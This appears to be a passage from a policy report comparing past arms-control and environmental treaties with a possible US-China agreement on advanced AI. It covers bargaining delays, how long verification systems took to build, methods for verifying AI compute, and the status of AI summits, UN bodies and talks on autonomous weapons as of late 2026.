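Eighteen states were supposed to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the main dispute was between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union objected to a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which it feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet chairmen began private talks in autumn 1966, and by the end of the year they had tentatively agreed on the basic ban on transferring and acquiring nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. It took another year and a half to satisfy allies and other countries, which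 wanted guarantees about inspections, civilian nuclear technology and disarmament.

### Why a veto causes delay

If every country would gain from a deal, it isn't obvious why the right to block it should slow things down. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, offer an explanation in which nobody is confused or badly informed. Their model has n players, at least three, who must divide something worth 1. Each round works as follows:

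1. Every player can declare a minimum share and promise to reject anything lower. Each promise holds with probability ρ. Otherwise the player finds a "loophole" and can back down, as a government might when new data undermine the reason it gave.
2. Chance selects one player to propose a division, and that player's own promise lapses.
3. The others vote. If the proposal fails, everybody waits for the next round, and the value of a deal is multiplied by δ, a number just below 1.

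Suppose there are three players, everyone must agree, ρ is 0.8 and δ is 0.95. In one equilibrium, meaning a situation where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, each player expects

v = (1 − ρ²) / (3(1 − δρ²)) ≈ 0.31

Waiting for the next round is then worth δv, or about 0.29. Each player demands 1 − 2δv, or about 0.42. If one of the two voters backs down, there is just enough for everyone (0.42 + 0.29 + 0.29 = 1). If both promises hold, the voters want 0.84 between them, which would leave the proposer with 0.16, so the proposer prefers to wait. This happens in 64% of rounds (0.8 × 0.8), so a deal takes 2.8 rounds on average. To prevent the deadlock, a player would have to cut the demand to 0.29, which is no better than waiting.

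Three players can avoid this if they all make moderate demands that always leave room for a deal. This arrangement is fragile because whenever somebody backs down, the proposer keeps the difference, which tempts others to demand more and claim it for themselves. With more players, somebody is more likely to back down, so the temptation is stronger. With n players, immediate agreement is possible only if ρⁿ⁻² is at least ½. When ρ is 0.8, that allows up to five players. Beyond five, if all players follow the same strategy, the shortest possible average wait at this ρ is 1.5 rounds for six players, 2.9 for seven, 6.8 for eight and 51 for ten.

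If a proposal can pass with one vote against it, the players agree in the first round. A player who demands too much now risks being left out of the deal, so players undercut one another until no one asks for more than they expect to get by waiting. In the published version, *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) call unanimity "uniquely inefficient" because every other voting rule removes the delay.

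The model also suggests that frequent meetings help. A tough stance has less force if the next round is tomorrow. When the gaps between rounds are very short, immediate agreement is always possible, though deadlock can still occur. Cold War delegations often met daily for weeks or months, according to Sokov, while the main UN climate conference meets once a year.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Every player gains from a deal, and everyone knows how much there is to divide. Players give up nothing by making a promise. Each promise lasts one round and has the same probability of failing, independently of the others. Players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. A vote also binds the players who lose it, and Miettinen and Vanberg leave out any harm the result might do to those players.

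Real conferences don't fit some of these assumptions well. In the model, 40 independent states could agree without delay only if each promise held with a probability of at least 98%. At 90%, they would practically never finish. Yet a conference of about that size finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably in part because states negotiated in blocs.

A more serious problem for treaties is that a state can refuse to sign after losing a vote. In the model, the others lose nothing when one player is left out. But an arms treaty without a major military power may be worth much less to everyone else, so a vote can produce a text quickly without solving the problem.

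### Ozone and climate

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols were both agreements to limit gases that damage the atmosphere. Montreal required a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Kyoto's target for industrialised countries was a cut in greenhouse gases of only about 5% from 1990 levels, but this was far harder to achieve.

CFCs were a minor product of the chemical industry. A limited number of companies made them, and one American firm, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A worldwide rule also suited American producers because it bound their foreign competitors too. Greenhouse gases came mainly from coal, oil and gas, which supplied most of the world's energy, and no substitute was ready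 at a similar cost.

The cost affected ratification even more than it affected negotiation. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was finished, it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto exempted them, and President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it.

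Under Kyoto's rules, this refusal led to a longer delay. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%, so after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia waited until 2004 to ratify. On the day the European Union backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, President Putin promised to speed up ratification. This resembles the bargaining in the model, with a country using its veto to get better terms.

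The Montreal and Kyoto protocols differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference affected their timing. For example, the harm to the ozone layer was easier to see, since scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Comparing Kyoto with the later Paris Agreement helps a little, because both dealt with climate change and both had to reach thresholds of 55 countries and 55% of emissions (worldwide emissions for Paris) to take effect. Paris let each country choose its own target and did not legally require the country to meet it. It took effect less than seven months after opening for signature, partly because President Obama could join without a Senate vote. Despite its lighter obligations, Paris took longer to negotiate than Kyoto, and the United States has since left it twice.

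### The test ban

In 1996, talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests were nearly finished when India refused to accept the text. India had linked the treaty to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, according to the Acronym Institute, and also objected to the rules for entry into force. The talks in Geneva ended without consensus on 9 August. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority on 10 September.

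This got around India's veto in the conference, but India could still keep the test ban from taking effect. The treaty must be ratified by all 44 states on a list of countries that took part in the conference and had nuclear reactors, and India is one of them. Thirty years later, nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

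The drafters included the list because some nuclear powers did not want to give up testing unless India, Pakistan and Israel did too. But the list also lets any country on it that would rather have no treaty block the ban from taking effect. If the test ban had needed only 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, it would have been in force since about 2001, though perhaps without several of the countries most likely to test.

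Even so, the treaty has had some effect. All the states that signed it are complying, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). But the ban lacks full legal force, and these states have no right to demand an inspection on another country's territory.

### Were the fast treaties just easy?

Some treaties may have been fast partly because they required little or left out the countries that mattered. The SALT I freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 came quickly but had no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the most intrusive checks and took the longest.

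The objection is right that the main powers stayed out of the Ottawa treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. But the objection is wrong that the treaty asked little of its members. They had to stop using and making anti-personnel mines, destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten. They have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines.

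All five of those powers accepted the weaker rules from the consensus talks. On landmines, governments could have either a ban without the main military powers or modest limits with them. A slower negotiation might eventually have produced a ban that included those powers, but nothing in the consensus talks suggested that it would.

Leaving out the main powers was tolerable here because much of the treaty's benefit is local. A country that clears its minefields protects its farmers and children whatever the United States or Russia does. But it may still feel exposed if a neighbour keeps its mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty.

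The objection does not apply to all fast treaties. The Montreal Protocol required real cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and its early members included the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community. New START bound the two countries with by far the most nuclear weapons, and it included inspections. Both had advantages that other talks lacked. Affordable substitutes existed for the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and New START's negotiators had a tested model to work from.

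### An AI agreement between a few leading states

Agreement should come faster when fewer states are involved. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, three states can agree immediately if their promises hold at least 50% of the time, and five can if their promises hold about 79% of the time. The model doesn't cover talks between two countries, and talks can also deadlock in the earlier two-party models it builds on.

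Voting would help much less than it did in Ottawa. If the United States and China are the only two parties, each has a veto under any voting rule. A larger group could outvote one of them, but a limit on dangerous AI that leaves out a leading developer would not remove the danger. The leading states could still draft the core in private and have a wider conference add to it later, as happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A simple threshold for entry into force, without a long list of required members, would avoid the test ban's problem.

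Negotiators on AI would be at a disadvantage because they would have no template, so they would start closer to SALT I than to New START. They would have to find a way to compare countries with different strengths, and neither side would have years of inspections to draw on.

Advanced AI resembles ozone in that few companies can build the most capable systems, which makes the industry easier to regulate. It resembles climate in that the abilities that make these systems dangerous also make them valuable, and no obvious substitute keeps the benefits. A narrow limit on a few especially risky uses might be cheap enough to win agreement as the Montreal Protocol did, while a general limit on capability would probably meet the kind of resistance that Kyoto did.

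Researchers disagree about whether the rivals would first have to trust each other. Wan and colleagues think that strong verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Sokov, an arms control researcher, argues that states make verifiable treaties because they don't trust each other, and that leaders can decide to negotiate even in a crisis. The table supports Sokov, at least on starting talks, since the INF negotiations opened in one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. But those negotiations broke down in 1983 and did not resume until 1985.

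The nuclear treaties give a rough idea of how long a deal takes to enter into force once leaders have settled its outline. SALT I took 16 months, New START 19 and the INF Treaty 20. START I took more than eight years, and SALT II never entered into force because President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An AI deal could easily be among the slower ones if leaders tied it to a wider dispute, such as one over exports of advanced chips.

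## How long does it take to build a verification system?

Specialists already knew how to check compliance with the nuclear treaties that took effect within two years of a settled outline, an advantage that an AI agreement would not have.

Building a verification system involves inventing methods that work, agreeing on rules for using them, and getting trained inspectors or instruments into place. These jobs have taken very different amounts of time:

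| System | Inventing the methods | Agreeing on the rules | Putting people or instruments in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, original version | Step by step up to the late 1960s | 1970 to 1971 | Country by country from the early 1970s |
| Nuclear safeguards, reform after Iraq | 1991 to 1996 | July 1996 to May 1997 | In force for 8 parties by December 1999 and 90 by March 2009 |
| INF Treaty | Before the talks turned to inspections | By December 1987, with factory procedures settled in December 1989 | January to July 1988 |
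| New START | Mostly inherited | April 2009 to April 2010 | First inspections in April 2011 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly during the treaty talks | Treaty text by September 1992, detailed procedures by May 1997 | First inspection in June 1997 |
| Test ban | Sensors already monitored earlier test bans | 1994 to 1996 | Under construction since the late 1990s |

### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

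The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It calls its system of accounts, inspections and cameras "safeguards". According to the IAEA Bulletin (1999), governments were wary of safeguards at first, and the earliest version covered only research and experimental reactors. Between 1965 and 1967 governments agreed to extend safeguards to reactors of all sizes and then to plants that process nuclear fuel. The agency had years of experience by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its board could approve a model agreement for the treaty's members in 1971.

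Under that agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. They measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the agency usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that it can notice a theft before the country could finish a weapon.

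The model agreement gave inspectors little power to look for sites that a country had not declared. Baker lists several explanations from experts: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, doubted that most countries could build them, and thought governments would never let inspectors roam freely. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had been inspecting.

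*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency worked to fix the weaknesses in its inspection system. From 1991 to 1996, the agency carried out technical studies, legal analysis and field trials. One of the new methods was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material. A committee of member states then negotiated the Model Additional Protocol from July 1996 to April 1997, and the agency's board approved it in May 1997.

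The five years of preparation included some political work. The agency consulted governments throughout, so many disagreements had come up before the committee first met for its nine months of negotiation. Governments also made the text easier to accept by weakening it. For example, the agency had proposed that countries report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment, but the protocol requires reports only on exports.

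The slowest part came afterwards, because each country had to accept the protocol separately. By December 1999 the board had approved 46 protocols, and eight of them were in force. By March 2009, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, 90 parties to the treaty had a protocol in force, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran were among those that did not.

The agency saved some time by dividing the reform in two, so that only measures that needed new legal authority had to wait for the protocol. The others, such as environmental sampling at sites that inspectors could already enter, began in January 1996, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2016).

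The reform appears to have worked. Baker found no known major failure where the protocol was in force, whereas the older system had missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. But the protocol has had few real tests. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Inspectors detected undeclared nuclear activities there but could not establish the details.

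### Missiles, chemicals and nuclear tests

The INF Treaty shows how quickly governments can deploy inspectors when the methods are ready. Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, found that specialists had developed the treaty's verification methods before the subject came up in the talks. The work became useful only when the politics changed.

The United States had no inspection agency when it signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. President Reagan ordered one on 15 January 1988, and its director, General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February. By mid-March the agency had picked 200 inspectors and escorts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. There was no time for a full training programme, so Lajoie chose experienced officers whose judgement he trusted, many of whom spoke Russian. The first teams flew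 out in late June, less than seven months after the signing. Over the next 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites, the Federation reports.

The equipment took longer. In July 1988 American inspectors began watching the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where they planned to check missiles in closed rail cars with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The two governments did not agree on the equipment and procedures until December 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lifflander (2015) recalls that they were still arguing in March 1990 over whether CargoScan was ready, and that a missile left the factory during the dispute. Some of this delay was avoidable. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the United States had sometimes used more complicated instruments than it needed.

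New START dropped permanent factory monitoring, which Baker says was reportedly expensive and not very useful. The treaty relied mainly on visits in which inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. The American inspection agency already existed, so inspections could begin about two months after the treaty took effect. But even small equipment changes required the other side's consent. When American engineers replaced an old radiation detector with a lighter one, inspectors could use it only after lengthy discussions with Russia. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

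The chemical weapons inspectorate had to serve many governments, while the INF agency served one and could borrow its staff from the armed forces. The first chemical weapons inspection came more than four years after the convention was signed, but the inspectorate had to wait for slow ratifications, so that gap is a poor measure of the time needed to build the inspectorate.

The test ban shows that countries can build much of a verification system without a treaty in force. Only the on-site inspections have to wait until the treaty takes effect. The monitoring network uses about 300 stations that detect sound waves, shock waves or radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion. Governments may host stations whether or not the treaty binds them, and they have paid for construction for more than two decades. According to Baker, the network has detected all six of North Korea's known tests,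 including the first in 2006, when the network was still far from complete.

### What there would be to check in AI

AI companies train and run their most capable systems on thousands of specialised chips working together in large data centres. A treaty could restrict where the chips are, how much computation goes into training a model, what the model can do, or how people use it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine in detail three of the tasks involved in verifying such restrictions: locating chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run, and confirming that a test of a model's abilities is genuine.

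Locating chips is the easiest part to start. Owners would report their chips to a register, and inspectors would check a random sample at each site. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a check of 230 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.90). That chance is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. Cameras and seals would make it harder to move chips between visits.

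This method would have the same weakness as the early nuclear safeguards, because it would check only what a country declares. In 2024 there were already millions of relevant chips and no central record of where they were. New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, rather than relying on intelligence agencies to find secret data centres.

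Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is to account for their time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did in 95% of those hours, the owner could hide at most 12,000 chip-hours a day. A forbidden training run that needs 5 million chip-hours would then take almost 14 months. But if ten such centres pooled their hidden hours, they could finish in six weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to cover many sites at once, including fairly small ones.

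Chips training a model often draw more power than chips running a finished one, and they exchange data in a different pattern. A determined government could disguise these differences. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a model uses 20%. Slowing the training to 20% would hide the difference, and the training would need only twice the time or twice as many chips.

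The use of a model is hardest to monitor if copies spread, because inspectors would have to find all of them. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that define how it behaves. Keeping them inside a few well-guarded data centres would help, but only if nobody had already stolen a copy.

### How ready the methods are

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, divides the main verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. The group includes Chinese and Western researchers. Most of the methods other researchers propose fit this scheme.

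Oversight includes registers, inspections, audits and interviews with staff. These methods need little new technology and have precedents in arms control. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 UN brief, also includes protection for whistleblowers, and warns that developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace outside checks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that registers would take less than a year to set up, and that physical inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them. The drawback is that inspectors visiting a data centre could learn trade or military secrets.

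Proof-based methods aim to confirm a claim without revealing those secrets. For example, a company could record what its chips do and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, so that it could not change the record later. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen calculations from the record on a secure computer system. If the results differed, the record would be false. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes capturing the evidence with devices on network cables and checking it on computers with no outside connection. Its fallback, if the technique matures enough to become the better choice, is zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

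The recalculation needs a data centre that both the United States and China trust. Each would have to believe that the other had not hidden a weakness in the equipment. Scher and Thiergart say this could take years of collaboration. Some existing chips can already run approved code in a sealed environment that neither side can look into, which could help with testing a model. It is unclear whether that environment would withstand an attack by a major government.

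Infrastructure-based methods build the checks into the equipment. A chip could report its location, or inspectors could limit how much data flows between groups of chips, so that the chips can still generate text but cannot efficiently train a large model together. These limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, though they might also block the generation of images and video. A more ambitious idea, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. A tamper-proof case encloses both and disables the chip if somebody opens it.

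Scher and Thiergart give the following estimates:

| Method | Years to design and put into use |
|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Less than 1 |
| Identifying a chip's task from its power use and data traffic, after inspectors have temporarily seen the code | Less than 2 |
| Secure processor and case added to existing chips | 1 to 3 |
| Sealed environment for approved code | 1 to 4 |
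| Locating chips by how fast they respond to servers | 2 to 4 |
| New chips with stronger built-in security | 2 to 5 |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2, plus mass production |

They had low confidence in most of these figures. They also assumed that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and called their assumptions very optimistic. The estimates are therefore better read as the time needed in a well-funded emergency than as a forecast.

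The estimates are also from November 2024, and they count the years from when somebody starts the work seriously, so it would be a mistake to subtract the two years since then. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues still described the methods as varying in maturity and wrote that practical arrangements would need further research and testing.

Finding staff could also cause delays. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The INF agency was able to fill its teams with military officers. Governments could similarly lend AI specialists from their own agencies, but they have few to spare, and industry would keep trying to hire them.

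### Work that money cannot speed up

Extra money helps less when steps have to follow one another. Engineers need a design before a factory can make a chip, and they need the chip before they can test it. The time that such a sequence takes is called serial time. If S is the serial time, P is the time that one team would need for the remaining work and k is the number of teams that can share it, the whole project takes

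T = S + P/k

Suppose a secure processor needs 24 months of steps that must be done in sequence and 24 months of work that can be divided among teams. One team would finish in 48 months, two teams in 36, and ten teams in just over 26. No number of teams could finish in less than 24. Starting a year earlier would save more time than going from two teams to ten.

Building verification into new chips involves the longest fixed sequence of steps. Even after engineers have designed and tested a chip, replacing a large share of the world's existing chips takes more than a year. Adding a secure processor to existing chips is quicker, because the extra part can be simpler and slower than the AI chip. One version, which would only report a chip's location, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, though inspectors would first have to find the chips.

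Building trust in the equipment can also involve steps that have to happen one after another. Each side has to examine a finished design for hidden weaknesses, then confirm that the factory made what the design shows. If either side finds a problem, engineers have to repeat some steps. The disputes over CargoScan and the New START detector suggest that this can be slow even for one machine, and an AI treaty might need millions of secure processors.

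Scher and Thiergart list six projects that should start well before anyone needs them:

- secure processors that can enforce different rules
- data centres that both sides trust
- tracking of existing chips
- tracking of the factories and suppliers that make new ones
- chips that can run models but not train them
- strong protection for model weights

None of the six requires a signed treaty. A government can order companies on its own territory to report their chips and can pay for research on secure hardware. Protecting weights from the most capable governments could take many years, but developers have a commercial reason to do it anyway. The work would also help with domestic regulation if no treaty followed.

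Some early steps could backfire. Scher and Thiergart suggest stricter export controls to keep chips in fewer countries, but acknowledge that this might lead China to build up its own supply faster. They also advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would find it much harder to get permission to enter.

Other work has to wait for political decisions. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes building verification tools without knowing which claims governments most want to check. Some tools would be useful for several kinds of rule, others for only one. This favours starting with general tools, such as secure processors and devices that record network traffic, and leaving specialised ones until the outline of an agreement is clearer.

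### Whether to wait for better checks

Some researchers think good verification has to come before any serious agreement. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, published by AI Frontiers, quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was unsure whether the United States would pause AI development because China might not pause too. If neither government can see what the other is doing, each has a reason to cheat first. Better verification technology could partly reduce the fear of being cheated, and the INF case supports preparing it early.

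Baker recommends starting with a limited system and improving it later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. SALT I relied on satellites, and fifteen years later the Soviet Union accepted inspections for medium-range missiles, then for long-range ones. Early inspections let governments learn that foreign inspectors could do their work without taking all of the host country's secrets. Scher and Thiergart add that access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who may enter a data centre, count its chips and talk to its engineers does not need a chip that reports its own location.

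A weak verification system may stay weak, and it might also give governments false confidence. About twenty years passed between the IAEA's model agreement and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and the agency's members did little to strengthen the system until then. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, is a worse precedent. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the convention, until defectors exposed the programme.

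Past experience supports starting early, provided that the first agreement lets inspectors do more later. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that existing agreements already allowed special inspections at undeclared sites, so countries didn't have to ratify anything new. The additional protocols, by contrast, took many years to spread. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical body approve new instruments or add sites to the inspection list. Governments might resist giving it open-ended powers, as they did in nuclear talks, but negotiating a new treaty for each improvement would be much slower.

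The first limit could also be set high enough that crude checks would detect violations. If it applied only to training runs that need more than 50,000 chips in one place, intelligence agencies might find an undeclared site without any special hardware. A much lower limit would require better methods, since a country could spread the work over many sites with 5,000 chips each. Governments could put the higher limit into practice sooner, but it would help only if smaller training runs could not produce the systems they want to prevent.

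## How far have international talks on AI got?

By December 2026, governments had not begun to negotiate any limit on AI training runs. They had issued several joint declarations, appointed a scientific panel, written a treaty on AI and human rights, and spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons. The United States and China had also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

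| Talks | Began | Step reached | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Mandate to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding | None |
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 | Open for signature since September 2024, not in force at the end of 2025 | Parties must protect human rights when they use AI |
| AI summits | November 2023 | Political declarations | None |
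| United States and China | May 2024 | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | September 2024 | Experts in office since February 2026 | None |
| Manchester Compact | November 2026 | British proposal | None |

### The summits

Britain announced in June 2023 that it would host a summit on AI safety. Less than five months later, on 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration at Bletchley Park, warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The signatories promised little beyond cooperating on research and meeting again.

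The summit still had practical results. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models, and an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began to review the science for governments. The group published its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to discussing limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed in a statement to work out thresholds at which AI's risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not join the statement. Sixteen AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several leading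 developers have since published such policies, but they can rewrite them, and no government committed to enforcing them.

Governments left the Paris summit in February 2025 without agreeing on any risk thresholds for AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

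Both countries returned to endorse the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, as did China. Almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it in all. It was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and everything in it was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. By July, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) was describing the United States and China as drifting further apart. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

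The AI summits have gained signatories while moving away from the dangers that prompted the first one. But summits on military AI have lost signatories. Around 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at The Hague in 2023. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

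### The United Nations

In September 2024, UN members promised in the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration, to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. They needed another eleven months to agree on the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

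The panel has to summarise the research once a year, without recommending policies. Governments discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise each meeting, so governments do not have to negotiate a treaty text. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

The climate talks give a rough idea of how soon a treaty can follow a panel like this. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in late 1988 and opened the framework convention for signature in June 1992, about three and a half years later. If an AI treaty took as long from the appointment of the AI panel, it would open for signature in the second half of 2029. But the General Assembly had opened formal treaty talks on climate by December 1990, and it has not decided to do so for AI.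 The climate convention also set no binding limits on emissions.

The two leading AI powers disagree about the UN's role. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and sees talks with Washington as an addition, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The General Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did on the panel, but its resolutions do not bind the US government or American companies.

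### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the first treaty devoted to AI. Its AI committee first met in April 2022, and the member governments adopted the text 25 months later, in May 2024. This was slightly faster than the average trade agreement, even though the European Union and 11 countries from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part.

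A party to the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess the risks and give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or take its own measures. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

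These exceptions probably made agreement easier, since the treatment of private companies was one of the most disputed points. They also make the convention a poor model for limits on advanced AI, because a government could comply fully while a company in its territory trained the most capable model in the world.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. That is a low threshold, and ten signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Yet the convention was still not in force at the end of 2025, almost 16 months later. The intellectual property treaties also had low thresholds and did not take effect quickly.

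### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The longest talks concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same treaty under which governments failed to agree on a landmine ban in the 1990s. The parties agreed in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and then moved slowly:

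- From 2014 to 2016, experts met informally three times.
- In December 2016, the parties created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Its first session slipped from August to November 2017 because some countries had not paid their dues.
- In 2019, they adopted 11 guiding principles, which are not binding. One is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.
- In December 2021, a review conference, which the parties hold every five years, ended without a mandate to negotiate.
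- In November 2023, the parties told the experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument by the next review conference, without deciding whether it would be binding.

Outside this forum, support for a treaty grew. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for one by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

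The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*) and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 parties, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). If all 98 states were parties, they made up 77% of the membership.

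Under a consensus rule, that majority was not enough. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, which threw the conference into disarray. Most states then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Over the next days the wording became steadily weaker:

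| When | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main parts in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument that was presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
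| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a specific mandate for a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report. In Løvold's account, the two countries together gradually weakened the text, but only Russia kept objecting to the last few words. The majority's proposal, which included the 2028 deadline, failed.

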